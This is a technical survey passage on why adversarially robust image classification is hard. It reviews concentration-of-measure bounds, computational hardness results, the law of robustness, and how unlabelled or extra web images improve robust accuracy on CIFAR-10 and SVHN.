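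However, more data can remove this limit because a perfect classifier for the two spheres exists. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It learned to separate the spheres perfectly with 50 million examples. When trained on one million, it got 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes wrong and had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

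Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated distribution. Let κ(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. They proved that if a classifier's standard error exceeds κ(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of its error region.

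To see why, suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than b from the error region. By the definition of κ, at most a share κ(b) of all inputs lie farther than b from these inputs. The error region is larger than κ(b), so part of it must lie within b of them, which contradicts the assumption.

When distances are scaled so that a typical input has length 1, κ(b) falls exponentially with b²·d for spheres, Gaussians and many other distributions. A very small error rate is then enough to make most inputs vulnerable. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of images is concentrated.

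### The error-region definition and an exponential lower bound

Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition of robust error, under which the adversary wins only if the classifier gives the altered input x′ a label other than the true label of x′ itself. The usual definition instead compares the classifier's label for x′ with the true label of the original input x.

For example, suppose the true label is + for positive numbers and − for negative ones, and the adversary moves the input from 0.1 to −0.1. A perfect classifier then answers −, which is wrong under the usual definition but right under the error-region definition. These results are reversed for a classifier that always answers +. The two definitions agree if the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, as researchers assume for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

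*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2020) uses the error-region definition to prove a lower bound on sample complexity. Chen and colleagues note that this bound is exponential in the input dimension. It can be so large because of concentration. To keep robust error at or below one half against steps of length b, a classifier needs a standard error of at most κ(b), and in the worst case standard error falls only in proportion to 1/n. On a sphere with d = 3,072, steps of 0.1 require a standard error of about 10⁻⁷ or less, which takes on the order of 10⁷ examples. Steps of 0.2 require about 10²⁷ examples.

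This does not contradict the 2026 theorems about voting, because they use the usual definition, under which a classifier need not predict the true label of every altered input.

The exponential bound would apply under the usual definition if small changes never altered the true label, but on a concentrated distribution some small changes must alter it. If dogs make up less than half of the inputs, more than half are not dogs, so almost every dog is a small step away from an input that is not a dog. The bound therefore cannot apply to images whose true labels stay the same under steps of that size.

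### Limits that apply to perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the usual definition and derive limits even for classifiers without any standard error. Their inputs lie in the unit cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that no part of the cube is too densely populated, so that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, then a random input from that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a straight-line distance ε, with probability at least

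1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

(This uses Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction to the exponent in the original proof.) If a class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough to make 99.3% of its inputs vulnerable. For comparison, the cube's longest diagonal is 55 when d = 3,072.

The theorem guarantees very little for the usual perturbation set. Suppose the label depends only on whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube and ε is 8/255, the adversary can change the label only when that pixel is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of inputs however many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak for this kind of adversary and that such examples leave little room to improve it.

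For straight-line distance, the result depends on U. One experiment tested how dimension affects the result by replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. Going from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels doubles both an image's length as a vector and the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier, so the limit is essentially unchanged relative to image length. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool, which shows a weakness in their training. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed roughly doubled.

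CIFAR-10 has almost as many dimensions as the enlarged MNIST (3,072 against 3,136), but networks trained on it were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that more varied images spread over more of the cube, which lowers U and raises the unavoidable error. But they did not measure U, and a shortage of training data could also explain the difference.

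*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a smooth function generates images from k independent Gaussian hidden factors. Smooth means that a step of length t in the factors changes the image by at most L·t. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for over 80% of images, any classifier changes its answer somewhere within a distance of 2L. If images are scaled to the same typical length as the vector of factors, about √k, this distance is a small fraction of an image's length when k is large and L is not.

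They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with an image generator that had 100 hidden factors. It implied that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of images by changes of at most 10% of the image's length. Changes of 0.2% were enough to fool an adversarially trained network that often, so the limit left room for a fiftyfold improvement. The limit also does not rule out a low robust error at the usual ε of 8/255, because changing every colour value by that much is only about 6% of the image's length if a typical value is 0.5.

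Fawzi and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to human vision. If people can withstand small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many factors.

### Measuring concentration in image datasets

Finding one sizeable region that most images are far from is enough to show that images are not concentrated. Gilmer and colleagues found such a region for MNIST by drawing a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most. About 1% of the images lie beyond it, and the average image is 6.59 away from it. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer to the data than the geometry required.

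In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a general method that searches a chosen collection of sets for the one with the fewest images nearby. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) then found much better sets by searching among half-spaces. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best error region from the earlier method left 18.1% of images vulnerable. A half-space that met the same requirement on standard error left only 6.3% vulnerable, so concentration allows a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%.

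This measurement is better evidence about the distribution than distances between individual images. Because half-spaces are simple, the share of sampled images near one reliably estimates the share of all images near it. But the half-space belongs to a hypothetical classifier that is wrong inside it and right everywhere else. Building that classifier would require the true labels, and the classifier may not be learnable from examples. The measurement also uses the error-region definition, so it does not test whether the classes themselves overlap.

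Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region of very small volume. A robustly classified input needs a margin of ε around it in which the label stays the same, and in high dimensions such a margin takes up nearly all the available volume. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, the part left inside the margin has at most (1 − ε)^d of the ball's volume, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072. A robust classifier does exist if the classes occupy small enough regions and those regions are far enough apart.

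Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such classes localised, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. To test for localisation, they fitted a box around all the images of a class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which those images vary most. For vegetable-seed pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, the average volume of the box was e^(−0.8·d), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the unit cube. At 96 × 96 pixels, it was e^(−2.91·d).

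These estimates are rough because most of the images were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of 300 originals per class, but the conclusion does not depend on precise values. For perturbations of the size that fooled their networks, a factor of about 0.0003 would make U so large that the guarantee from Shafahi and colleagues drops below zero.

As image resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food photographs and more than twentyfold for identifying which AI generator had made a picture. If concentration of measure were the main cause, the stronger localisation at high resolution should have made the networks harder to fool.

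The assumptions behind the concentration results therefore appear to fail for images, at least for perturbations of the usual size. Overlap between classes is harder to rule out by measurement, but the way researchers choose ε suggests there is little. If people would give every picture in B(x) the same correct label as x, then human judgement is a perfectly robust classifier, and the lowest possible robust error is zero. The exceptions are pictures that were ambiguous from the start and those that people misread after an attack. Such pictures would have to cause errors on about a quarter of the test set to account for all of the robust error of the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison.

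## The case that computation or model size is what binds

Robust error can stay high even when a robust classifier exists and the training set contains enough information to identify it. This can happen if no feasible algorithm finds that classifier or if the network is too small to represent it. The 2026 theorems on voting rule out neither possibility. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner, for example, must minimise robust training error exactly, with no limit on computing time.

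### Enough examples but too many candidates

Bubeck and colleagues argue that examples are rarely the obstacle if computation is free. Suppose the learner has a list of M candidate classifiers, and one of them is perfectly robust. A candidate with robust error above α gets through n random examples without a robust mistake with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−αn). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore below M·e^(−αn), and this falls to one third when

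n = (log M + log 3) / α

With M = 2^3072 candidates and a target error of 10%, about 21,300 examples are enough, fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 training set, but no computer can check that many candidates.

Bubeck and colleagues extend the argument to classes that neural networks can generate. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. For a generator with ten million weights, that is more than ten million examples. The theorem therefore rules out an exponential need for data in such cases but does not show that existing datasets are large enough.

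### Hiding the robust rule

To show that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues built a task whose robust rule is hard to find. In a one-dimensional illustration of the idea, one distribution gives −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the other gives 0 with probability 2/3 and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard Gaussian, yet every value of one is at least 0.73 from every value of the other. With more points, the two distributions can match the Gaussian in as many moments as desired. Bubeck and colleagues also blur the points slightly.

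They then choose k secret directions in d-dimensional space. Along these directions, one class follows the first distribution and the other follows the second. In all other directions, both classes are Gaussian. Anyone who knows the secret directions can tell the classes apart, and the adversary has to change an input along many of them to hide its class. Without that knowledge, the two classes look like the same Gaussian distribution.

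A final coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so a standard learner can read the label from it. An adversary with ε above ρ can overwrite this coordinate, so a robust learner has to find the secret directions. On the order of d examples contain enough information to do so.

The hardness proof covers algorithms in the statistical-query model. Such an algorithm chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of at most τ. It has no access to individual examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T such queries. Logistic regression and gradient descent fit this model because a gradient is an average over examples. Adversarial training also fits because the worst perturbation of an example depends only on that example and the current network.

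Each query can distinguish only a tiny share of the possible sets of secret directions from a plain Gaussian. The number of queries needed is therefore exponential in a power of d, even when τ is exponentially small. A sample of polynomial size cannot provide answers that precise, so more data does not help these algorithms. A better algorithm would have to use the examples other than by averaging them. The only known algorithms that gain an exponential advantage this way solve linear equations over finite fields, and Bubeck and colleagues doubt that anything similar would work on their real-valued task.

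### Cryptographic versions

A sequel, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extends the hardness result to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose one class consists of random 1,000-bit strings and the other of 1,000-bit outputs from 500-bit seeds. The generator has at most 2^500 outputs among the 2^1000 possible strings, so fewer than one random string in a billion is within 100 flipped bits of any output. A classifier with unlimited computing power could therefore tolerate an adversary who flips 50 bits. But no efficient classifier does much better than guessing, even when no bits are flipped.

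In this example, the robust classifier takes too long to run. The sequel makes only the learning hard, by using a generator whose secret key is a pair of large prime numbers. A classifier that contains the key runs fast, and the number of examples needed to determine the key is on the order of its length in bits. Computing the key from those examples is infeasible if the cryptographic assumption holds. As before, an extra coordinate can make standard classification trivial.

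Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this construction. The classifier can use the key to identify an intact output but not to repair a damaged one, so it has to try every combination of bits that the adversary might have flipped. For ten flips in 1,000 bits, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. The paper solves this problem with error-correcting codes, which store a message with enough redundancy to undo the damage. In this version, there is a fast robust classifier that tolerates flips in one eighth of the bits, but learning any useful robust classifier is infeasible if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

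Another of their tasks is based on the difficulty of decoding noisy linear equations. In this task, a learner can generate unlimited new examples of both classes, but an efficient learner still cannot become robust, so neither collecting nor generating more data would help.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, showed that cryptography is not essential to making robust learning computationally hard. They start with any problem that is hard to learn, repeat every input bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as one more bit. A standard learner can copy the last bit. An adversary who may flip k bits can change that bit, but cannot change the majority value among the copies of any original bit, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem.

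In all these tasks, one fragile feature reveals the label, and learning to predict the label from the rest of the input is infeasible even without an adversary. An efficient learner's robust accuracy would therefore stay near chance however many examples it had. Photographs do not seem to be like that, since the best CIFAR-10 model reaches about 75% robust accuracy and more training images still helped in the experiments by Ding and colleagues. Low robust training error, however, is not evidence against a computational obstacle, since a large network can memorise its training examples without finding the rule that works on new ones.

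Degwekar and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any task that has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one can be used to build one-way functions. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification produced cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks may have efficient learning algorithms that are still undiscovered. This is a plausibility argument, and it uses a strict definition of hardness, in which a single efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. Natural tasks could still be hard in a weaker sense.

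### The adversary's budget

Whether a class is learnable can also depend on how much the adversary may change an input. Gourdeau and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, which are true when every bit in some fixed set equals 1. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits and the set is one of two non-overlapping sets of 40 bits. The conjunction is true for about one input in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labeled "false".

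A classifier that always answers "false" has almost no standard error. But each set has 20 or more ones in at least half of all inputs. On such an input, an adversary who may flip 20 bits can turn the set's remaining zeros into ones, which makes that conjunction true. If that set is the right one, the classifier must then answer "true" under the error-region definition, which Gourdeau and colleagues use. The sample does not show which set is right, so every learner's robust error, averaged over the two possibilities, is at least about one quarter.

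They proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough when the adversary can flip on the order of log d bits, but not when it can flip more. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) showed in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that the number of examples needed grows at least exponentially with the number of flips. In the example above, each extra flip adds two bits to each set, which makes true examples four times as rare. A faster algorithm would not help here, but much more data would.

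The threshold differs between classes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows that, under suitable distributions, parities, which depend on whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones, are robustly learnable against any number of bit flips because a learner can identify the parity exactly. The threshold also depends on the definition of robust error. Under the usual definition, always answering "false" would be almost perfectly robust for the 40-bit conjunctions. The result therefore does not carry over to photographs whose true label is the same throughout the perturbation set.

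### A case where a better algorithm is enough

For Gaussian inputs, robust learning need not take much longer than standard learning. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, consider classifiers for which the share of inputs within a straight-line distance r of the decision boundary is at most K·r. For a half-space, K is at most 0.8. An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by its sign. It is nearly as accurate as the best classifier of this kind, but the polynomial's sign can change so often that a large share of inputs lie near a boundary.

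Penalising the polynomial for varying within distance r of an input would require computing its maximum over a ball, which is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra coordinate a stands for distance. They require Q to rise with a at least as fast as it can change with x. When an input x moves by at most r, the value of Q at a = 0 then stays between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), so there is no need to search the ball. The algorithm enforces the requirement on Q only on average and then smooths the result.

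The resulting classifier has a standard error within α of the best in the class, and a share of at most order K·r of inputs lie within r of its boundary. When K·r is at most of order α, the running time is about

d^(K²/α²)

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the time for learning without robustness, and statistical-query lower bounds suggest that even standard learning cannot be much faster. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, had already obtained a similar result for half-spaces.

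The hidden-direction task is not a counterexample, because its inputs are not Gaussian along the secret directions. The new algorithm is impractical, since the formula gives about 10³⁴⁹ steps for d = 3,072, K = 1 and α = 0.1. But the algorithm does show that robustness adds little to the computing time for one natural family of inputs, even when the labels are arbitrary.

### The law of robustness

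Model size could be a limit even for an ideal training algorithm. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of distance moved by its input. A small L means that a small perturbation cannot change the output much. They consider a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise level, so that it has fitted some of the noise as well as the signal. Up to logarithms and a factor for how much noise the model has fitted, they prove that

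L ≥ √(nd/p)

Keeping L constant therefore takes on the order of nd parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit the labels without any smoothness.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of a random input rarely stray far from their average:

P[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·e^(−dt²/(2cL²))

for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and some constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy this, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

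The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizeable share. One of the two regions has probability at most about e^(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

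Bubeck and Sellke applied this to MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They took its effective dimension to be between 15 and 150 instead of 784, the number of pixels, so nd is between about one million and ten million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The estimate matches these results only loosely, but it is closer than the old rule of one parameter per example, which would give tens of thousands.

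"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust model for ImageNet, with its 14 million images, needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the robustly trained networks of the time had. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension d, because the required number of parameters scales with nd, the number of training images times the dimension. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce nd to 560 million, a parameter count that existing networks had already reached. For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million if d counts all 3,072 colour values, and 1.75 million if d is the intrinsic dimension of 35 estimated elsewhere.

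Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The law concerns straight-line distance and squared error, while the experiments measure classification errors when each pixel may change by up to ε. The law also assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. Researchers failed to find such concentration in image datasets at the usual ε, although a mixture with many components might still fit the data.

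Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, relaxed the assumption to allow distributions with heavier tails. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters is at most a constant multiple of n, ignoring logarithms. For larger models, the number of parameters the theorem requires for smoothness falls from order nd to order n√d. Peter constructed distributions that show this weaker bound cannot be improved in general.

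More data makes the requirement stricter, because a model that must fit twice as many noisy examples equally smoothly needs twice as many parameters. A better optimiser cannot help if no model in the class fits the data that smoothly. But as Bubeck and Sellke point out, a training algorithm can avoid the requirement by stopping before it fits the noise.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one kind of model stays non-robust at every size. Bubeck and Sellke's proof that about nd parameters can be enough uses a function that has a smooth bump around each training input and is zero elsewhere. This function fits the training set smoothly but does not predict the labels of new inputs.

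### Fitting the training set and classifying new inputs

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* proves that robustly classifying new images can require a far larger network than robustly fitting the training images. If images of different classes are far enough apart, a network with on the order of nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly fit n training images of dimension d. To classify new images robustly, a network may need a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

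The construction places inputs on a grid. With ε = 0.1 and d = 20, each of the first 19 coordinates takes one of five values spaced 0.2 apart, which gives about 19 trillion grid points. Each point has an arbitrary label, which the last coordinate encodes by being slightly above or below ½. Points with different labels are at least 0.2 apart, so a robust classifier exists for any perturbation smaller than ε. But the adversary can set the last coordinate to ½, and the network then has to determine each grid point's label from the other coordinates. Fitting these labels requires a VC dimension at least proportional to the number of grid points. A network's VC dimension grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network has to be exponentially large in d.

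A learner of any size would also need to see a large share of the grid points to know their labels, so this task does not isolate model size as the obstacle. More data would help only if there were exponentially more of it and the network were exponentially larger too. No training algorithm could make up for a network that is too small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtained much better bounds for classes with a flat boundary because they required every input to be at least ε from that boundary. Here only inputs of different classes are far apart, and every input lies close to the boundary.

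The paper conjectures that limited expressive power, and not a poor training algorithm, causes the observed drop in robust test accuracy. Its own bound for data with intrinsic dimension k does not support this at the scale of CIFAR-10. The network size that it requires is of order

(2ε·√(d/k))^(−k/2)

With ε = 8/255, d = 3,072 and k = 35, this is about 11,000 parameters, ignoring constants, which is tiny for an image classifier. A requirement that grows exponentially can still be small when the base is close to one.

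### From smoothness to the robust generalisation gap

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust error on new examples a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved part of the connection, using squared error and straight-line perturbations. Let σ² be the noise level, the lowest average squared error that any predictor can reach on new examples, and let T be the model's training error without an adversary. The adversary can change the output by at most L·ε, so the robust training error is at most (√T + L·ε)². The robust error on new examples is at least σ². Therefore

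robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√T + L·ε)²

For example, with σ² = 0.10, T = 0.01 and L·ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. So a smooth model that fits noise has a robust generalisation gap even if it has enough parameters to satisfy the law. But the bound is largest at ε = 0, where it equals the ordinary gap from fitting noise, 0.09 in the example. The bound therefore does not explain why the gap is larger with an attack than without one.

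More and colleagues then asked how smooth a model can be if it fits below the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) had shown that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d) even without isoperimetry. More and colleagues obtained the same order when considering all smooth functions at once. With 50,000 examples and d = 35, n^(1/d) is only 1.36.

For functions with small robust error, the bound on L also depends on ε. For a fixed ε, it levels off as n increases, at a value proportional to 1/ε. In the example, any model that fits this far below the noise must eventually have L·ε of at least about 0.22, so a perturbation of size ε may change its output noticeably. But the bound applies only once n^(−1/d) is well below the gap between the noise and the training error. For a gap of 0.09 and d = 35, this takes about 10³⁷ examples, ignoring constants.

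More data would thus narrow the possible gap very slowly, while an algorithm that stops at the noise level would remove this lower bound immediately. More and colleagues ran no experiments and leave the losses used in classification to future work. Their bounds also do not include the number of parameters. It remains open whether a network with far fewer than nd parameters must have a high robust test error. Until that is settled, we cannot conclude from the law of robustness that model size causes the gap on CIFAR-10.

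## Whether more real examples close the gap

The rival explanations imply different results as the training set grows. If a shortage of data is the main obstacle, robust test accuracy should keep rising with more examples, even after standard accuracy has levelled off. If the data distribution makes some robust error unavoidable, robust accuracy should level off below standard accuracy however large the training set is. If the network is too small, it should begin to fail on its own training images as their number grows, and a larger network should then do better on the same data. If the obstacle is computational, of the cryptographic kind, robust test accuracy would stay near chance at every training set size.

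The learning rule is harder to test by adding real examples. In the artificial class Montasser and colleagues constructed, a single robustly trained classifier never becomes robust. In a milder case, such a classifier might improve steadily with more data but still need far more of it than a majority vote of several classifiers would.

### Training on subsets

Schmidt and colleagues varied the amount of data by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. The subsets were balanced between classes, and each contained all the smaller ones. They trained with several perturbation sizes, and on SVHN also with a larger network, then attacked every network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. For each subset size, they plotted the best accuracy that any of these settings achieved.

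On all three datasets, models needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. This result alone does not show which explanation is right, because if some robust error is unavoidable, robust accuracy will also reach any given level later than standard accuracy, or never.

SVHN is more informative because it has enough images for the curves to flatten. Standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Between those two points, extra images still reduced robust error, so the error they removed was avoidable.

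Schmidt and colleagues took the best result over all settings because they wanted to measure a property of the dataset rather than of one model. But they tested a few convolutional networks, all trained by the same method, so the result still depends on those networks. Another learner might need fewer images, as the networks with thresholding filters did on MNIST.

### Why the extra examples need few labels

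Collecting photographs is cheap compared with paying people to label them, so it matters which of the two is in short supply. An adversary can succeed on an input only if the classifier was already wrong about it or changes its answer somewhere in the perturbation set. Therefore

robust error ≤ P[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in B(x) ] + P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* builds on this split. The first term measures instability and does not depend on labels, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled inputs. It is also the larger term in practice. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 54.2%, of which only 12.7 percentage points were errors on unaltered images.

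Self-training is a simple way to use unlabelled inputs. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on its few labelled examples. That classifier then assigns a label, called a pseudo-label, to every unlabelled input, and the learner trains a second classifier robustly on the resulting data.

In the Gaussian model, the second classifier is the average of the inputs after multiplying each by its pseudo-label ỹ. Carmon and colleagues split this average into a signal and a noise part:

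w = (average of ỹᵢyᵢ)·θ + (average of ỹᵢ·noiseᵢ)

If a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the factor in front of θ is 1 − 2e. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore shorten the signal without changing its direction, and only the direction affects the classifier's predictions. With a third of them wrong, the signal is a third as long, and the learner needs about nine times as many inputs to reduce the noise by the same factor.

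In the earlier example with a million coordinates, a classifier built from one labelled example mislabels about 0.003% of inputs, so it would almost certainly label 15 new inputs correctly. A second classifier, built by averaging those 15 labelled inputs, has a robust error of 0.7%, the same as if a person had labelled them.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for 1% robust error. This matches the rate for labelled data. The bound by Carmon and colleagues uses n₀ labels, the number that gives modest standard accuracy, and 72 times as many inputs as their bound for labelled data, a factor that does not grow with d.

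*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* instead uses unlabelled inputs to find the line that joins the centres of the two clouds, since the combined data spread furthest along it. One labelled example then shows which end belongs to class +1. The proof uses on the order of d unlabelled inputs rather than √d.

Neither method gets around the Gaussian lower bound, so a learner in this model still needs more inputs. The minimum number of examples applies to labelled and unlabelled inputs counted together, because a learner that has labels can always ignore them.

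### Removing labels from real datasets

To test this on photographs, both groups hid the labels of most of a dataset and compared robust accuracy with and without them:

| Dataset | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With labels for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled (Uesato and colleagues) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled (Uesato and colleagues) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
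| SVHN, 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled (Carmon and colleagues) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The two SVHN rows use different values of ε, so results should be compared only within a row. In each row, the unlabelled images produced more than 90% of the improvement that fully labelled images would have produced.

Uesato and colleagues also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. With ordinary training, by contrast, standard accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional point of pseudo-label error. These results fit the view that the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its answer stable.

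### Adding 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10

Hiding labels shows how much unlabelled images help, but it adds no new images. To get more, Carmon and colleagues returned to 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web-search images from which CIFAR-10 was selected. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else, then took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that were close to the test images.

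Adding these 500,000 pictures raised robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 55.4% to 62.5%, a record in 2019, and standard accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The baseline was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for changing its prediction within the perturbation set.

The new images helped only when combined with robust training. Ordinary self-training on the same 550,000 images gave 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Altering the existing images was not a substitute for adding new ones. Two popular methods of cropping, masking and recolouring the original training set improved standard accuracy in ordinary training but added essentially nothing to robust accuracy.

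The gap between standard and robust accuracy narrowed only from 29.5 to 27.2 points, because both accuracies rose. Going from 50,000 to 150,000 images added roughly 3.5 points of robust accuracy, and going on to 550,000 added about another 3.5. If every further 3.7-fold increase also added 3.5 points, reaching 89.7% robust accuracy would take more than ten billion images. This estimate is rough, since Carmon and colleagues warn that difficulties in tuning the training runs obscured the trend.

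Uesato and colleagues drew on the same collection with a different filter and got less from it. They measured robust accuracy with an especially strong attack:

| Extra images | Network depth (layers) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.3% | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 86.8% | 55.0% |
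| 200,000 | 106 | 86.5% | 56.3% |

Adding 200,000 pictures without changing the network design raised robust accuracy by less than one point. Under a weaker attack, the networks trained with and without the extra pictures had differed by five points, so the apparent value of extra data can depend heavily on the attack used to measure it.

Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the enlarged sets was low even for the training images. The 34-layer network had become too small, as the model-size explanation predicts, and deeper networks added three more points. They did not report results for the deeper networks without the extra images, so it is unclear how much of that gain depended on the new data. At least on CIFAR-10, too little data and too small a model seem to limit robust accuracy together. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024),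 which covers training largely on generated images, nevertheless recommends smaller models trained on more data and calls this consistent with a large robust sample complexity.

### Which extra images help

Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop at 500,000 images to images that did not resemble CIFAR-10. In a smaller test with 4,000 labels, adding 32,000 unlabelled images from the web collection raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 48.6%, while adding the same number from CIFAR-10 raised it to 54.1%.

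Carmon and colleagues calculated how irrelevant unlabelled inputs affect sample complexity in the Gaussian model. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs comes from the two classes and the rest is pure noise, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/α, and the total number by 1/α². If half of the inputs are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many in total. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, extra data that was only half relevant still gave a noticeable gain.

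A systematic difference between the extra data and the original task can do more harm than noise. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divided the distance between each class mean and its counterpart in the extra data by the distance between the two classes in the extra data. If this ratio is below a constant of at most 1/4, and some technical conditions hold, self-training reaches 1% robust error with nearly the same number of unlabelled inputs as before. If the ratio can be 1/2 or more, some extra datasets leave the classifier with a robust error of at least 49%. For example, the extra inputs might form two clusters separated along a direction unrelated to the classes, and self-training then learns that direction instead of the right one. The ratio in this example is about 0.7 if the clusters are as far apart as the original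 classes.

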